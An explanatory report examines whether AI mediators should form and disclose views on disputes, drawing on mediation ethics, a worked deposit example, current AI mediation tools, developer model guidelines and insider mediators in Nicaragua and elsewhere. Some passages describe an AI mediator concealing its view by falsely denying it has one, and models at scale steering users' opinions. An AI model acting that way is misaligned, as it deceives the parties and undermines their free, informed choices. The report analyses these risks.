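# Should an AI Mediator Have Opinions of Its Own, and Should It Show Them?

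## What a mediator does, and what it means for one to have a position

In mediation, a third party called the mediator helps people in a dispute reach their own agreement, but has no power to impose one. Divorcing couples use mediation, as do companies in contract disputes and governments and armed groups trying to end a war. In the last few years, software built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, has started to do some of this work. An AI mediator is software of this kind that does some or all of a human mediator's job. Its designers must decide whether it should have its own view of the dispute and, if so, whether it should tell the parties. Human mediators have argued about the same questions in their own work since at least the 1990s.

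### Mediation, arbitration and moderation

Most mediation laws define mediation similarly, according to the notes on mediation by UNCITRAL (2021), the United Nations commission on international trade law. A third person helps the parties negotiate an amicable settlement and has no authority to impose a solution. The parties usually choose the mediator, agree on the procedure and decide which issues to discuss, and they may leave at any time. A typical mediation begins with a preparatory meeting, after which each side gives the mediator a short paper on the history of the dispute and what it hopes to get. The parties then meet in sessions to work through their options, and they write down any agreement as a settlement. If they don't agree, they can still go to court.

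After hearing both sides, an arbitrator, unlike a mediator, issues a decision that binds them. Contracts often provide for mediation followed by arbitration. LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri v2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026) describes a supplier of start-up contracts that sends disputes first to an AI mediator and then, if the parties have not settled, to an arbitration company. The parties to an arbitration are paying for the arbitrator's opinion, which is legally enforceable. A mediator's opinion has only the weight the parties choose to give it. This is one reason many jurisdictions keep the roles apart. According to UNCITRAL, they do not let a mediator later act as arbitrator or judge in the same dispute unless the parties agree to it.

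A moderator keeps a discussion in order, whether or not there is a dispute to settle. In Deliberative Polling, a method the political scientist James Fishkin introduced in the 1990s, a random sample of the public discusses a policy in small groups, and the organisers poll the participants before and after. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) explain in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* that organisers train the moderators not to express opinions, and that nobody asks the participants to reach a shared conclusion.

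On social media, "moderation" usually means policing abusive posts. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) distinguishes moderators, which detect harmful content, from mediators, which try to understand a quarrel and calm it down. In the paper's system, a language model first assesses how fair the conversation is and what emotions are involved ("judgment"), then writes messages to the people arguing ("steering"). So even a mediator that aims only to calm a quarrel may start by assessing who is treating whom badly.

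### How far mediators go into the substance

Mediators differ in how much they share their own views of a dispute. Riskin (1996), in *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques*, called the two ends of this range facilitative and evaluative, and mediators still use those terms. A facilitative mediator helps the parties negotiate and leaves them to judge the merits. An evaluative mediator assesses the merits, for example by saying what the case is worth, or proposes terms. The American law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, in *A Mediator's Style Can Make a Difference*, counts four things as evaluation: giving an opinion of the case, commenting on one party's position, suggesting an outcome, and predicting how a court might decide.

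Riskin meant this as one axis of a grid. The other runs from narrow problems, such as how much one party should pay the other, to broad ones, such as how to improve conditions across a whole industry. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Has the evaluative label outlived its usefulness?*, a blog post by a mediator, practitioners have largely forgotten this second axis.

*Mapping Mediation* (1998), a reply to Riskin, argued that evaluation by a neutral third party should not be called mediation, although it granted that processes mixing the two can be useful. UNCITRAL, by contrast, lets a mediator recommend settlement terms if the parties ask for them.

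The legal scholar Ellen Waldman described a middle course in 1997, and the Wolters Kluwer post recommends it. Waldman sorted mediators by what they do with legal and social norms. Some let the parties choose the standards by which they will judge a settlement. A "norm-educating" mediator tells the parties what the law or the industry standard is, but they remain free to ignore it. A "norm-advocating" mediator insists that any agreement respect the norm, as a mediator in a disability discrimination case might. A norm-educating mediator can explain a rule to both sides without forming any opinion on which of them has broken it.

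Much of a mediator's knowledge comes from private meetings with one party, which mediators call caucuses. It would normally be improper for a judge to discuss a case with one side alone, but UNCITRAL regards such talks as useful in mediation, provided that the mediator tells the other party they are taking place. A party in caucus will often admit a weak point or name a figure it would accept but has not offered. If a party asks the mediator to keep something confidential, the mediator may not pass it on. After a round of these meetings, the mediator may know more about the dispute than either party does, and it would be odd if the mediator never formed an opinion as a result.

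### Four meanings of "neutral"

People who call a mediator neutral can mean that the mediator has no stake in the outcome, has no preference among the outcomes, has no opinion on the merits, or treats both sides even-handedly. A mediator can easily be neutral in one of these senses but not in another.

UNCITRAL's notes state that a mediator should usually have no professional, financial or other interest in the dispute and its outcome, but they accept that the fee may depend on the outcome. A mediator who earns a bonus for any settlement has a stake in whether the parties settle, but not in the terms. An unpaid volunteer who mediates between two neighbours over late-night music has no stake, because the volunteer gains nothing either way, but may still prefer that the music stop at ten out of a belief that sleep matters more than parties.

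An opinion on the merits is also different from a preference about the outcome, and a mediator can have either without the other. A retired engineer who mediates between a homeowner and a builder may be certain that the builder laid the foundation badly, yet be equally content if the builder repairs it, the builder refunds the money or the homeowner drops the matter. A family mediator may want the children to stay together without having any idea which parent has behaved worse.

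In conduct, the engineer can listen to the builder as patiently as to the homeowner and ask both equally hard questions. A mediator with no stake, preference or opinion can fail to do this, for instance by letting the more fluent party do all the talking. UNCITRAL points out, however, that fair treatment may require a mediator to spend longer with one party than with the other.

Two of the four meanings have their own names. Neutrality is having no preference among the possible outcomes. Impartiality is treating the parties even-handedly, whatever the mediator thinks of the merits. A mediator has a *position* if it has a view of who is right or which outcome is better, or if its conduct favours one outcome. The engineer therefore has a position and is impartial. The conduct part of the definition matters most for language models, because a model's proposals may, for example, favour landlords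 in case after case even if its instructions and output contain no opinion about landlords.

### Three stances, and a dispute over £1,200

An invented case shows what a mediator can do with a position. A tenant has moved out of a flat, and the landlord wants to keep the whole £1,200 deposit to pay for a stained carpet and repainting. The tenant wants all of it back, and says the carpet was old and the marks on the walls were ordinary wear. An AI mediator talks to each of them separately, goes through the photographs, and privately estimates that a tribunal would give the tenant about £900.

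That estimate is an opinion on the merits, so it is a position. The mediator can hold it without preferring a particular outcome, and may be just as satisfied if the two settle at £700 the same evening.

A mediator with *no position* would never have made the estimate. It would ask each party which costs they accept and which they dispute, carry offers back and forth, and perhaps explain how the tribunal works. If the tenant asked how much a tribunal would award, it could truthfully say that it had not assessed the case, and mention where to get advice. It would also have to avoid steering the parties towards a particular outcome, because a system that nudges every offer towards £900 has a position even if it has never written down a figure and tells the parties it has no view.

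With a *withheld position*, the mediator has the £900 estimate and does not state it, but does not deny having it. Most of the conversation could look the same as before, but if the tenant asks what the mediator thinks, it replies that it has formed a view and will not share it, perhaps adding that the agreement ought to be the parties' own. It is harder for the mediator to keep the estimate from showing in how it treats the parties than to avoid stating it. If it presses the landlord for receipts and asks nothing comparable of the tenant, the landlord may well guess what it thinks.

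With a *declared position*, the mediator tells both parties that it expects a tribunal to award about £900, and explains why. They can use this estimate as they like. The landlord might offer £750 at once, and the tenant might accept it to end the dispute. If the talks fail, neither party should be able to use the estimate as evidence in the tribunal, since UNCITRAL's view is that settlement suggestions made in a mediation should not be admissible elsewhere. A mediator can also declare a position before the talks begin, though some hardly need to, such as the insider mediators whom parties trust because of their known ties to the conflict.

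A fourth possibility, *concealment*, is easy to confuse with withholding. The mediator conceals its position if it has the £900 estimate but, when the tenant asks about it, answers that it has no view. It also does so if it promises at the start to form no opinion, forms one anyway and never corrects the promise. In both cases the parties come to believe something false about the mediator, which would not happen if it said that it preferred not to answer. The case is less clear when nobody asks because both parties assume that software has no opinions. If the company behind the mediator has encouraged that assumption in its advertising, silence is at least close to concealment.

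These stances do not match Riskin's axis exactly. A facilitative mediator may have no view or may be withholding one. An evaluative mediator who gives an estimate has declared a position, but one who proposes £600 only because it is halfway between the last two offers does so without any view of the merits.

### What AI mediators do now

AI systems do three of a mediator's jobs: messaging the disputants, running a discussion and drafting a joint statement. Few do all three.

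Adri, an AI mediator that the New Hampshire company Dyspute.ai relaunched in January 2026, communicates with disputants by message. In Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri*, the company's founder, the lawyer Renee Jackson, gives a withheld security deposit as an example of a dispute that rarely reaches a human mediator because mediation costs more than the claim is worth. Each party first chats privately with Adri about what happened and what a solution would look like. According to LawNext, each party then corrects a summary of its own chat, the two exchange summaries, and Adri generates a settlement proposal for them to vote on. Each party sees how the other voted, but its reasons go only to Adri and any human mediator supervising the case, so this channel serves as a caucus. Adri can then revise its proposal, or the parties can make offers directly to each other, and Adri will remove hostile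 language from those offers on request. The process allows up to 15 proposals over seven days.

Jackson told Mediation Magazine that Adri does no legal analysis and does not estimate how a case would go in a particular jurisdiction. Mediation providers have asked for something like a score for the strength of a claim. Jackson is wary of building one, partly because parties might rely on it and partly because language models tend to be optimistic about anyone's case. In the deposit dispute, Adri would therefore have to propose a sum without an estimate like the £900, and a single number gives the parties little help in judging whether the system favours one side.

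The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform hosts spoken online discussions for groups of, ideally, 8 to 15 people, without needing a human moderator. Software manages the queue of speakers, moves the group through its agenda and privately prompts quiet participants to speak. AI has a limited role in this. Language processing picks out the arguments the group has discussed least and suggests them in those prompts. Gelauff and colleagues call their strategy neutral and observational, and they left out interventions that were technically possible but did not fit it. Because the participants do not have to agree on anything, the platform does only part of a mediator's job. Researchers who have put language models into groups that do have to decide something have also tended to be cautious. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) describes an experiment in which the researchers deliberately kept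 the model from recommending an option, so that the group would feel that the decision was its own.

For the drafting of joint statements there is an example from a war. Between April and July 2024 more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders took part in a process that Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, ran with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate dialogues, and then a joint one. In each, participants answered questions anonymously in their own words and voted on one another's answers. The organisers then looked for answers with support on every side. One of their two measures gives a statement *s* the lowest rate of agreement it has in any group:

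a_min(*s*) = min { a(*s*, G) : G is one of the groups }

Here a(*s*, G) is the share of group G that agrees with *s*. A statement supported by 95% of one group and 40% of another scores 40%, so it ranks below a statement supported by 70% and 65%, which scores 65%. A large group's support therefore cannot make up for a small group's objections. A model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series extracted the separate ideas from the statements that did well and wrote a clear version of each, under instructions to keep the participants' own words and phrases. Human experts reviewed the drafts before the participants cast a final vote.

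Konya and colleagues name impartiality as one of two principles behind the process, meaning that it should represent participants' views without bias and give them equitable influence on the result. The model did not need a view on the conflict to do its task, but it still had to word its drafts, and in this conflict wording can imply a side. In their paper, the researchers left out terms such as "occupation" to avoid imposing their own description on the experiences of Israelis and Palestinians. They acknowledged that the term has a recognised meaning in international law and is central to the lives of many participants. Some readers will see the omission as taking a position, though using the term would have looked that way to others.

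## The case for a mediator that has no view or keeps it to itself

The case for an AI mediator that has no position, or withholds the one it has, can start from the rules that human mediators already follow. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005) of the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution are among the most prominent in the United States. The three bodies first issued them in 1994, and the 2005 revision is still current. A separate code for family mediators changed more recently. AFCC's *2025 Revision of the Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025) reports that its drafters had subcommittees on technology and self-determination, among other subjects.

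### What the mediators' own rules require

Standard I makes self-determination the basis of mediation. Each party must decide voluntarily, making "free and informed choices as to process and outcome". A mediator may not undermine their self-determination to raise a settlement rate, to earn more, or to please a court that wants a smaller caseload.

Standard II requires impartiality, which it defines as "freedom from favoritism, bias or prejudice". A mediator who cannot be impartial must withdraw. The mediator must also avoid conduct that gives the appearance of partiality, so a mediator can break this rule without favouring anyone.

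The Model Standards do not forbid a mediator to have an opinion on the merits. They restrict the mediator's interests more tightly than UNCITRAL does, since a mediator should not agree to a fee that depends on the result. But a mediator with no stake who privately thinks the tenant is owed £900 has broken no rule. The risk comes from telling the parties, because the landlord may think the mediator has taken the tenant's side even if the mediator weighed the evidence without favouritism. The rule on appearances is therefore a reason to keep an opinion private, but not to avoid having one.

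The political scientist Oran Young argued in *The Intermediaries* (1967) that a third party has a meaningful role in an international crisis only if the main antagonists see it as impartial. Young meant that it gains nothing by helping either of them and can control any feelings of favouritism, so an impartial mediator may still have such feelings. A government that mediates can also offer aid or threaten sanctions, but an AI mediator in a deposit dispute cannot, so it depends even more on the parties' trust.

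### The agreement should belong to the parties

A mediated settlement binds the parties only because they chose it, so it matters a good deal what produced the choice.

Suppose the tenant in the £1,200 dispute would happily take £700 and a good reference to help find another flat. The mediator, which cannot know how much the reference is worth to the tenant, announces that a tribunal would award about £900. The tenant starts to think of £700 as a £200 loss and holds out for more, and the landlord, annoyed, withdraws the offer of a reference. The mediator has forced nobody, but by announcing a figure it has prevented a deal that suited both of them better.

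The same figure from the landlord would have had less effect, because the tenant expects a landlord to bargain. The New York State Bar Association's *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* makes this point about lawyers who mediate. Parties reasonably expect a candid assessment from a neutral and rely on it more than on an advocate's, so a mediator may not exaggerate in the ways that American ethics rules tolerate from an advocate in negotiation. How much a third party's opinion sways people is an empirical question, which Spada and Vreeland, for example, have studied in an experiment with discussion moderators.

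The difficulty with this argument is that, under Standard I, the parties' choices should be informed. A tenant who accepts £300 without knowing that a landlord usually cannot charge for ordinary wear has not made an informed choice. Under the Model Standards, the mediator should make the parties aware of the importance of consulting other professionals, and may recommend a separate neutral evaluation. That works well for two companies with lawyers, but advice about a £1,200 deposit could cost more than the sum in dispute. A norm-educating mediator, in Waldman's sense, can provide some of the missing information by explaining the rule on wear.

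### Each side has to be willing to confide

A caucus is useful only if the parties say things in it that they would not say to each other. The Model Standards therefore forbid a mediator to pass on what a party says in private, "directly or indirectly", unless that party consents. A mediator that announces its opinion risks breaking this rule, because the opinion may indirectly reveal what a party said in private.

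Say the mediator has told both parties that it expects an award of £900. The landlord then admits in caucus that the carpet was eleven years old, and the mediator's estimate rises to £1,050. If it announces the new figure, the tenant can guess that the landlord has admitted something damaging. If it keeps repeating £900, it misstates its estimate. A mediator that never announced an estimate does not face this choice. One that does announce an estimate can avoid the problem by using only documents both sides have seen, and telling them so, but the estimate will be worse because it leaves out what the mediator learned in caucus.

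Proposals can leak confidential information in the same way. If a landlord privately tells an AI mediator that £500 would be enough, and the mediator then proposes that the landlord keep exactly £500, the tenant may guess where the figure came from. So even a mediator with no view of the merits has to be careful about what its proposals reveal.

A mediator that keeps its view to itself prevents the leak, but the landlord may still wonder whether the admission about the carpet has turned it against the rest of the claim. A mediator that never assesses the merits can reassure the landlord better, if the landlord believes that it makes no such assessment.

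### A fair process makes a poor result easier to accept

Most settlements disappoint somebody. *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), by the psychologist Tom Tyler, reported on interviews with more than 1,500 Chicago residents, many of whom had dealt with the police or the courts. Their view of those authorities depended more on whether they thought the procedure had been fair than on whether the result had gone their way. If mediation works the same way, a landlord who gets back less than hoped will still sign, and pay on time, as long as the process seemed even-handed. If the mediator has openly sided with the tenant, the landlord can blame the mediator for the result.

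In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) quotes a working mediator who has opinions but manages them by aiming to be "multi-partial", which means favouring everyone equally and treating each party's account as valid even where it differs from the mediator's own. In this mediator's experience, favouring one party can make the conflict worse and deprives the participants of the sense of fairness that the process depends on.

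Tyler's research gives stronger support for impartiality than for silence. Judges tell people they have lost, and many of the losers still consider the procedure fair. The research doesn't show whether a mediator that announced an opinion and treated both sides well would lose the landlord's goodwill. It does suggest that silence will do little good if the parties feel the mediator isn't listening to them.

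### One system, millions of disputes

The other arguments also apply to human mediators, but this one is mainly about AI. An AI mediator has the same leaning in every dispute it handles. A human mediator who leans towards tenants affects perhaps a hundred disputes a year, and another who leans towards landlords may offset that effect.

Some made-up numbers show the difference. Let 10,000 human mediators handle 100 deposit disputes each, a million in all, and let each lean one way or the other by about £30. If the leans are independent and centred on zero, their average has a typical size of

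£30 / √10,000 = £0.30

per dispute, or about £300,000 over the million. If one AI system with a £30 lean towards tenants handles them all, it moves £30 million from landlords to tenants. No single landlord would notice £30.

The comparison overstates the independence of human mediators, who often have similar training and backgrounds and may share a bias that does not average out. The biases of language models from different companies may not cancel out either. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 by Yujin Potter and colleagues, in which people talked about politics with several language models. The researchers asked the models to include their own subjective thoughts but did not ask them to persuade anyone. The conversations made people of all political orientations more likely to say they would vote for Biden, by up to two percentage points. If several companies' models lean the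 same way, a choice of AI mediators does not solve the problem.

AI companies make this argument themselves. *Claude's constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave and has final authority over their training, warns that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views "could have an outsized effect on society". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* raises a related concern about the company's own power. If OpenAI trained its models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

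Pushing every dispute the same way is sometimes fine, however. If landlords routinely charge tenants the price of a new carpet for an old one, a mediator that corrects this a million times treats similar cases alike, which we usually want from a legal system. Stray likewise does not treat the shift towards Biden as proof of bias, because it matters whether good arguments or omissions caused it. The argument from scale is strongest where reasonable people disagree about the right outcome, or where the model might be wrong and nobody is checking.

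### The mediator with nothing to hide

Those who accept these arguments still disagree about whether the mediator should have an opinion at all. Some want a mediator that builds its output only from what the parties say, and so has no opinion of its own to hide. The Israeli–Palestinian process of Konya and colleagues, which included an instruction to keep the participants' own wording, came close to this. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts group statements from participants' written opinions, also comes close.

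The designers still need some standard for a good draft. Stray proposes one for AI answers on controversial topics, called maximum equal approval. For a text *x*, let f(*x*, G) be the share of group G who would agree that the text fairly includes their view, among others. With two sides, A and B, the best text is the one that makes this share as large as possible subject to

f(*x*, A) = f(*x*, B)

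Nobody has to like the text or agree with it. Taken strictly, Stray's rule differs from the lowest-group score that Konya and colleagues used. A text with 75% approval on one side and 65% on the other does better on that score than one with 60% on both, but Stray's rule excludes it because approval must be equal on both sides. On the most bitterly disputed questions, even the best text might reach only 20% on each side, because people in a heated conflict tend to see careful and balanced accounts as biased against them.

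A developer could apply this to deposit disputes by showing many landlords and tenants summaries of sample cases and asking whether each summary was fair to their side. This would test how fairly the mediator describes a dispute, but the settlement figure would still have to come from the parties' offers.

Stray distinguishes a mediator with no position from one with no influence on what people think. A mediator with no position should still let the parties persuade each other. A developer could train a model until conversations with it left opinions unchanged, but the result would be perverse. If the tenant produced a dated receipt for the carpet and the landlord was about to concede, the training would have rewarded the model for suppressing the receipt.

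The best objection from the other camp is that a mediator that cannot judge the merits cannot protect anyone. Suppose the tenant admits to one stain and asks for £1,000 of the £1,200, while the landlord insists on keeping everything. A mediator working only from the parties' statements might propose the midpoint, £500. If the tenant had admitted nothing and asked for the full £1,200, the midpoint would have been £600, so admitting the stain cost the tenant £100. The Model Standards also require human mediators to make some judgments about the parties. For instance, mediators must take appropriate steps if they learn of domestic abuse, and should look for ways to help a party who seems unable to follow the options.

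Such a mediator may also be impossible. In *Online Deliberation with the Neutral, Unbiased and Artificial Facilitator*, Alnemr and Niemeyer examine Sophie, an AI facilitator for online discussions, and argue that neither human nor artificial facilitators can be neutral. Even a system that only repeats what people tell it has to choose what to repeat and in what order. To use Stray's measure, somebody has to decide what the sides are and which positions are significant enough to represent. The sides are usually obvious in a dispute between two people, so this objection is weaker there than in a national debate, but the mediator still has to choose which points to put in the summary.

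### The mediator that holds back

The other camp accepts that a competent mediator will form opinions but thinks it should keep them to itself, as a judge does. When Justice William Rehnquist declined to recuse himself from *Laird v. Tatum* in 1972, he wrote that a Supreme Court justice whose mind was completely blank about constitutional law would be showing a lack of qualification, not a lack of bias. Parties expect a judge to know the law and have views about it, and to hear both sides before ruling. Under their ethics code, US federal judges also should not comment publicly on the merits of pending cases.

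On this view, the private estimate of £900 helps the AI mediator do its work better, even though it doesn't share that conclusion with the parties. It can ask for the receipt because it has worked out why the carpet's age would matter to a tribunal. It can also recognise that an offer of £100 is far outside the normal range and suggest that the tenant get advice before accepting.

But a withheld opinion can also steer a dispute in those same ways. Asking about the carpet's age hurts the landlord, and a mediator with a different estimate might have asked about the marks on the walls instead. A language model generates each message from the text already in its context, so once an estimate is in its working notes, it can affect every later question, summary and proposal. Human mediators have the same problem, though they bring their private guesses to far fewer disputes.

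The comparison with judges also fails on accountability, which matters most to the nothing-to-hide camp. A judge eventually rules, usually with reasons, and the losing side can often appeal, but a mediator that withholds its opinion never has to give reasons for it. If the mediator's £900 figure is wrong and the right one is £400, the landlord may give up several hundred pounds under pressure based on an estimate they never saw and nobody could correct. At scale, the same mistake would recur in every similar dispute. I find this the more serious of the two camps' objections, because the parties can at least be told if a mediator is too weak to judge the merits.

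### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Developers' published rules come closer to asking models to keep their views to themselves than to asking them to have none. Anthropic wants Claude, by default, not to volunteer its views on politics, and compares this to the reserve of professionals who deal with the public. Where there is no empirical or moral consensus, Claude should represent several perspectives, and it should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. Claude can honestly decline to share an opinion (withholding, in this report's terms), but it may not create a false impression of itself (concealment). Anthropic also counts deliberately vague answers as a breach of honesty, so Claude may not use them to withhold a view.

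OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its guidelines for model behaviour, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new version rests on five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model undermines human agency by "substituting its own judgment" when it privately decides what someone "really" wants. Objectivity remains the default. A Taiwanese news report, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), says that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but that the model should not adopt one by guessing at their preferences.

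OpenAI and Anthropic both admit that their models do not always behave as described. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Even a model that followed these rules perfectly would need further instructions before it could mediate. Anthropic's default against volunteering opinions covers political and social topics, not the likely award for a stained carpet. With ordinary information, Anthropic wants Claude to volunteer what a user would probably want to know, unless other considerations outweigh this. The tenant would certainly want to know about the £900, so Claude might reasonably tell them unless instructed otherwise.

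The rules also assume that the people giving a model instructions want roughly the same thing, but a mediation has two users with opposed interests. A default that any user can override does not protect the landlord if the tenant, in caucus, asks the model to take the tenant's side. Both systems let the company running the service prevent this by limiting what users may change. The company can also instruct the model to give estimates or withhold them, so in practice it, more than Anthropic or OpenAI, chooses between the stances.

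## The case for a mediator whose position is known

The rules that American mediators follow are written for a mediator who arrives as a stranger and leaves once the parties settle. In much of the world, people would rather take a quarrel to a priest, an elder or a relative whose sympathies they already know. The best-known account of such mediators is *Mediating Conflict in Central America* (1991), by the sociologists Wehr and Lederach, who called them "insider-partials". Most later writers say "insider mediators". Their main example was a conflict in Nicaragua that Lederach had helped to mediate.

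### Confianza on the Atlantic coast

In 1981 fighting broke out between Nicaragua's Sandinista government and Indigenous peoples of its Caribbean coast, mainly the Miskito. The government moved nearly 20,000 people out of villages along the Honduran border, and another 30,000 fled across it, according to Mehuron's *Nicaragua's Homegrown Agents of Peace* (1991). In August 1987 the presidents of five Central American countries signed Esquipulas II, a regional peace plan. XCEPT's *The Central American Formula* explains that Óscar Arias, the president of Costa Rica, designed it. Under the plan's protection, the exiled Indigenous leaders asked the Moravian Church, the main church on the coast, to open a channel to the government.

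In January 1988 the Nicaraguan government and YATAMA, the Indigenous organisation, agreed on a Conciliation Commission. Andy Shogreen, the Moravian superintendent, led the commission's Moravian members. Gustavo Parajón, a Baptist pastor, represented the Protestant relief charity CEPAD. Lederach, an American Mennonite, was the technical assistant and the only foreigner. The parties' *Agreement on the Functions of the Conciliation Commission* (1988) gave the commission six tasks: to carry communication between the two sides, chair the talks, arrange the meetings, keep the process moving, make recommendations, and witness whether each side kept its promises. A purely facilitative mediator would not take on the last two.

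Wehr and Lederach explain the choice of mediators by *confianza* (Spanish for "trust" or "confidence"), meaning trust in a particular person that grows out of a relationship. Parties accept an insider mediator because of a connection that existed before the mediation and will continue after it, whereas they accept an "outsider-neutral", the type Wehr and Lederach consider common in post-industrial societies, because they have no connection with that person. A Miskito leader deciding whether to come home from exile could ask what Shogreen had done over the past ten years, and could expect to find him still on the coast ten years later.

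Accounts differ on who trusted whom. In Mehuron's, the Moravians had built good relationships with the Sandinistas in the early 1980s, so both sides trusted the same people. Global Peace Warriors' short biography *John Paul Lederach* describes something closer to a partnership between the Moravians, most of whom came from the same peoples as the insurgents, and Parajón, whom the Sandinistas trusted. The first account suggests a single AI mediator that both sides trust, while the second suggests two systems, each trusted by one side, which would be much easier to build.

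Much of the mediators' work was practical, such as negotiating the safe return of exiled leaders and carrying messages to and from the interior minister, Tomás Borge. They also opened each session with prayers and a reading from Scripture, which a neutral professional could hardly have done. At the first meeting the parties agreed to stop "offensive military action" without calling it a ceasefire, and Lederach told Mehuron that this wording let both sides move on to other matters.

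The results were mixed. Mehuron reports that the talks broke down three times before a "procedural" ceasefire later in 1988, and credits the team with ending the armed conflict that year. In a February proposal, YATAMA (1989) complained that the government had cancelled the fourth round of talks the previous June and that the peace process had been paralysed ever since. The same proposal renewed the commission's mandate. YATAMA had lost patience with the government but still trusted the mediators, roughly as Wehr and Lederach's theory would predict. The case is weaker evidence that such trust produces a settlement, and Wehr and Lederach's account of it comes partly from a member of the mediation team.

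The insiders worked alongside outsiders. YATAMA also wanted Canada, Costa Rica, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden to stay on as guarantors. Wehr and Lederach recommended this mixture, in which insiders supply knowledge and continuity and outsiders supply objectivity and distance.

### Touval's biased intermediaries

Sixteen years earlier, in "Biased Intermediaries" (1975), the political scientist Saadia Touval had challenged the same orthodoxy on different grounds. Touval argued that mediators are often biased, and that they don't need to be impartial to be accepted by the parties or to succeed. This contradicted Oran Young and most other scholars of the time. Zartman (2008), in *Bias, Prenegotiation and Leverage in Mediation*, traces the idea to the Middle East, where President Anwar Sadat of Egypt had just taken a risk on the mediation of Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state of Israel's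 main ally.

Sadat's bet makes sense if a biased mediator can persuade the side it favours to make concessions. Egypt wanted them from Israel, and the United States was better placed than a neutral country to obtain them. Zartman and Touval (1985), in *International Mediation*, argued more generally that parties accept a mediator because it can produce an attractive outcome, whether or not it is neutral. In 1966 Pakistan let the Soviet Union mediate its conflict with India, although Moscow had previously supported India. In Rhodesia in the late 1970s, each side complained that the British and American mediators favoured the other, but both accepted them because neither expected to win the war.

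Zartman and Touval chose to study mostly successful mediations, so the examples show that a biased mediator can succeed, but not how often. Zartman's later article also covers failures. In one, Turkey expected the European Union, which it saw as biased towards the Greek Cypriots, to help bring them to an agreement on Cyprus. The EU didn't, so Turkey faced the bias without getting any benefit from it.

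Zartman also distinguishes between bias from a mediator's past ties and bias in its conduct during the talks. Even a mediator with well-known ties must carry messages honestly and look for terms that give something to both sides. Touval's view is therefore compatible with requiring mediators to act impartially.

Smith responded to this literature and to Wehr and Lederach in *Mediator Impartiality* (1994). Smith has also called the dispute a "non-debate", because the two camps mean different things by mediation. Mediators who bargain with rewards and punishments don't need to be impartial, but seeming biased is an obstacle for mediators who only help the parties talk.

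Touval's argument gives an AI mediator little reason to take sides, because it lacks a government's leverage. The one exception would be if the mediator in the £1,200 deposit dispute belonged to a landlords' association whose members had promised to follow the mediator's recommendations. A tenant might prefer it to a neutral system because it could get the landlord to comply. But that power would come from the members' promise, and a human clerk with the same mandate would have it too.

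### How insiders handle their own loyalties

An insider mediator still has to decide what to say about the matter in dispute, because the parties may know where the mediator comes from without knowing what he or she thinks of a particular clause. In *The Inside Story* (Dziatkowiec, 2017), seven insider mediators who worked for the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva organisation that mediates armed conflicts, describe how they do this. The centre published the interviews to celebrate its staff, so they are better evidence of what insiders try to do than of how well it works. The mediators disagree about what to say, and the designer of an AI mediator faces the same question.

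Omeyya Seddik, a former opposition activist in Tunisia, makes the strongest case for a declared position. Seddik thinks mediators can stay impartial if they are open about their position from the start. Seddik's team in Tunisia wanted to keep the transition to democracy from collapsing, which already meant taking a side, because some of the people they dealt with wanted it to collapse. The team sometimes defended one option over another and explained why, while stressing that the parties had to decide. "If you don't define your position, no one will trust you," Seddik says, and adds that mediators who claim to be neutral in such conflicts are not being honest.

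Theerada Suphaphong, who works on Thailand's political conflicts, instead presents a range of options and never openly favours any of them. When one side asks why she doesn't condemn the other's behaviour, she answers that pointing fingers is not her role.

Alice Nderitu, a Kenyan who has mediated between communities in Kenya and Nigeria, admits that "deep down, you know who has the better case". She keeps that judgment to herself, hides her emotions, and avoids clothes that people might associate with one side. In her notebook she writes a question about what is best for the people, and she keeps returning to it. In the terms used for AI mediators, Nderitu is withholding a position, even though she is close to the conflict.

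David Lambo, who mediated in Nigeria, distinguished between process and outcome. In his view, the only outcome a mediator should prefer is an end to the violence, but a mediator who sees that an approach will make things worse may tell the parties so.

All four are even-handed in their conduct. Their colleague Shienny Angelita recalls that in East Timor, a rebel leader threatened to kill her team for supposedly siding with the government, while senior officials accused the team of being close to the rebels. The team responded by giving everyone the same messages and by travelling without security to show that it trusted both sides.

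Wallace Warfield mediated racial conflicts for the Community Relations Service, a US federal agency. In an interview for Civil Rights Mediation, he says that many of the agency's mediators, himself included, were arguably not neutral about the issues. He says the local police chief was smart enough to know that, and cared about whether the mediators could help and whether they could be impartial enough between the parties to do so.

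These accounts support a narrower claim than Seddik's. People can accept a mediator whose sympathies they know or can guess, as long as the mediator treats them fairly. It doesn't follow that a mediator should announce a view on each disputed point, and most of Seddik's colleagues don't. The position Seddik declared was a commitment to democracy, not a verdict on which party was right. In the deposit dispute, an AI mediator could do the equivalent by telling both parties at the outset that it will not propose charging a tenant for ordinary wear. Waldman called this norm-advocating mediation, and the mediator could do it without estimating what this tenant is owed.

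### Insiders and outsiders overlap

Wehr and Lederach tied the insider mediator to Central American culture and the outside neutral to post-industrial society. Espiau, in *Internal and partial mediation*, finds little scientific basis for confining insiders to one region, and cites a 2009 study that documented them in countries as different as Nepal, Uganda and Switzerland. Insiders also mediated in industrialized Northern Ireland, where Father Alec Reid worked among Catholics and the Reverend Harold Good among Protestants.

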